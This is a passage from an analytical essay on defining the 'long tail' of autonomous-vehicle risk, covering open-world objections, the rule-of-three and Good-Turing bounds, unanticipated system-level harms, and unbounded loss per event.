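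Companies mostly keep their training sets and records of near misses private or share them only with regulators, and most do the same with their driverless mileage. Researchers could still write a definition without these data, but they couldn't test it on several fleets to see whether it gives sensible results.

The fourth reason, that speakers lose little by being vague, is entirely inference. A company that defined its long tail would have to publish a number, and journalists would ask about it whenever it rose. Saying only that the tail is long avoids this risk. However, no document shows a company avoiding a definition for this reason. Engineers may simply not miss a definition of "long tail", because their working documents use narrower terms that are already defined, such as "triggering condition" and "critical scenario".

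### Can anyone define an open world in advance?

A more basic objection is that a complete definition is impossible, because public roads are an open world where things happen that nobody thought to list. Koopman and Widen criticize the assumption in ISO 21448 that developers can write complete enough specifications before deployment. Their examples include a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, and vehicles that dragged downed power lines along a street. In another case, a nearby concert overloaded the phone network and stranded robotaxis on a street unconnected to the event. An ODD for that street would be unlikely to include the concert schedule. Zhang and colleagues know of no method for defining an ODD completely, and conclude that the line between a fault in the system and an exit from its ODD may be vague.

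Testers can bound the combined probability of all unlisted situations without listing them, as long as they can recognize a severe event when it happens. The rule of three gives such a bound for a fleet that has had no severe events, whatever might have caused one. A Good-Turing estimate does something similar for the share of events that are of new kinds.

This reply is correct, so a definition doesn't need a complete catalogue of situations. But the bound applies only to driving similar to the driving that produced it, so a new city, season or software release can invalidate it. The bound is also unavailable to anyone who has to approve a vehicle before it has driven enough miles.

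Severe events can also be hard to recognize. The event rule has to define in advance what counts as harm, but an open world can produce harms the rule doesn't cover. Koopman and Widen give the example of robotaxis that draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are far safer than cars. Deaths could rise across the transport system even if the robotaxis were as safe as human drivers, and no single event in a fleet's records would show the increase.

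Finally, a limit on how often severe events happen doesn't limit the expected loss unless the loss per event is also limited. If severe events happen at most once per 100 million miles and each causes a loss of 1,000 points, the expected loss is at most 10 points per million miles. If one event could cause a loss of a million points, for example because an earthquake cut communications and thousands of stalled robotaxis blocked ambulances, the expected loss could be as high as 10,000 points per million miles. Choosing between those two figures requires an estimate of how bad the worst event could be, which is hard to make without some idea of what that event is.
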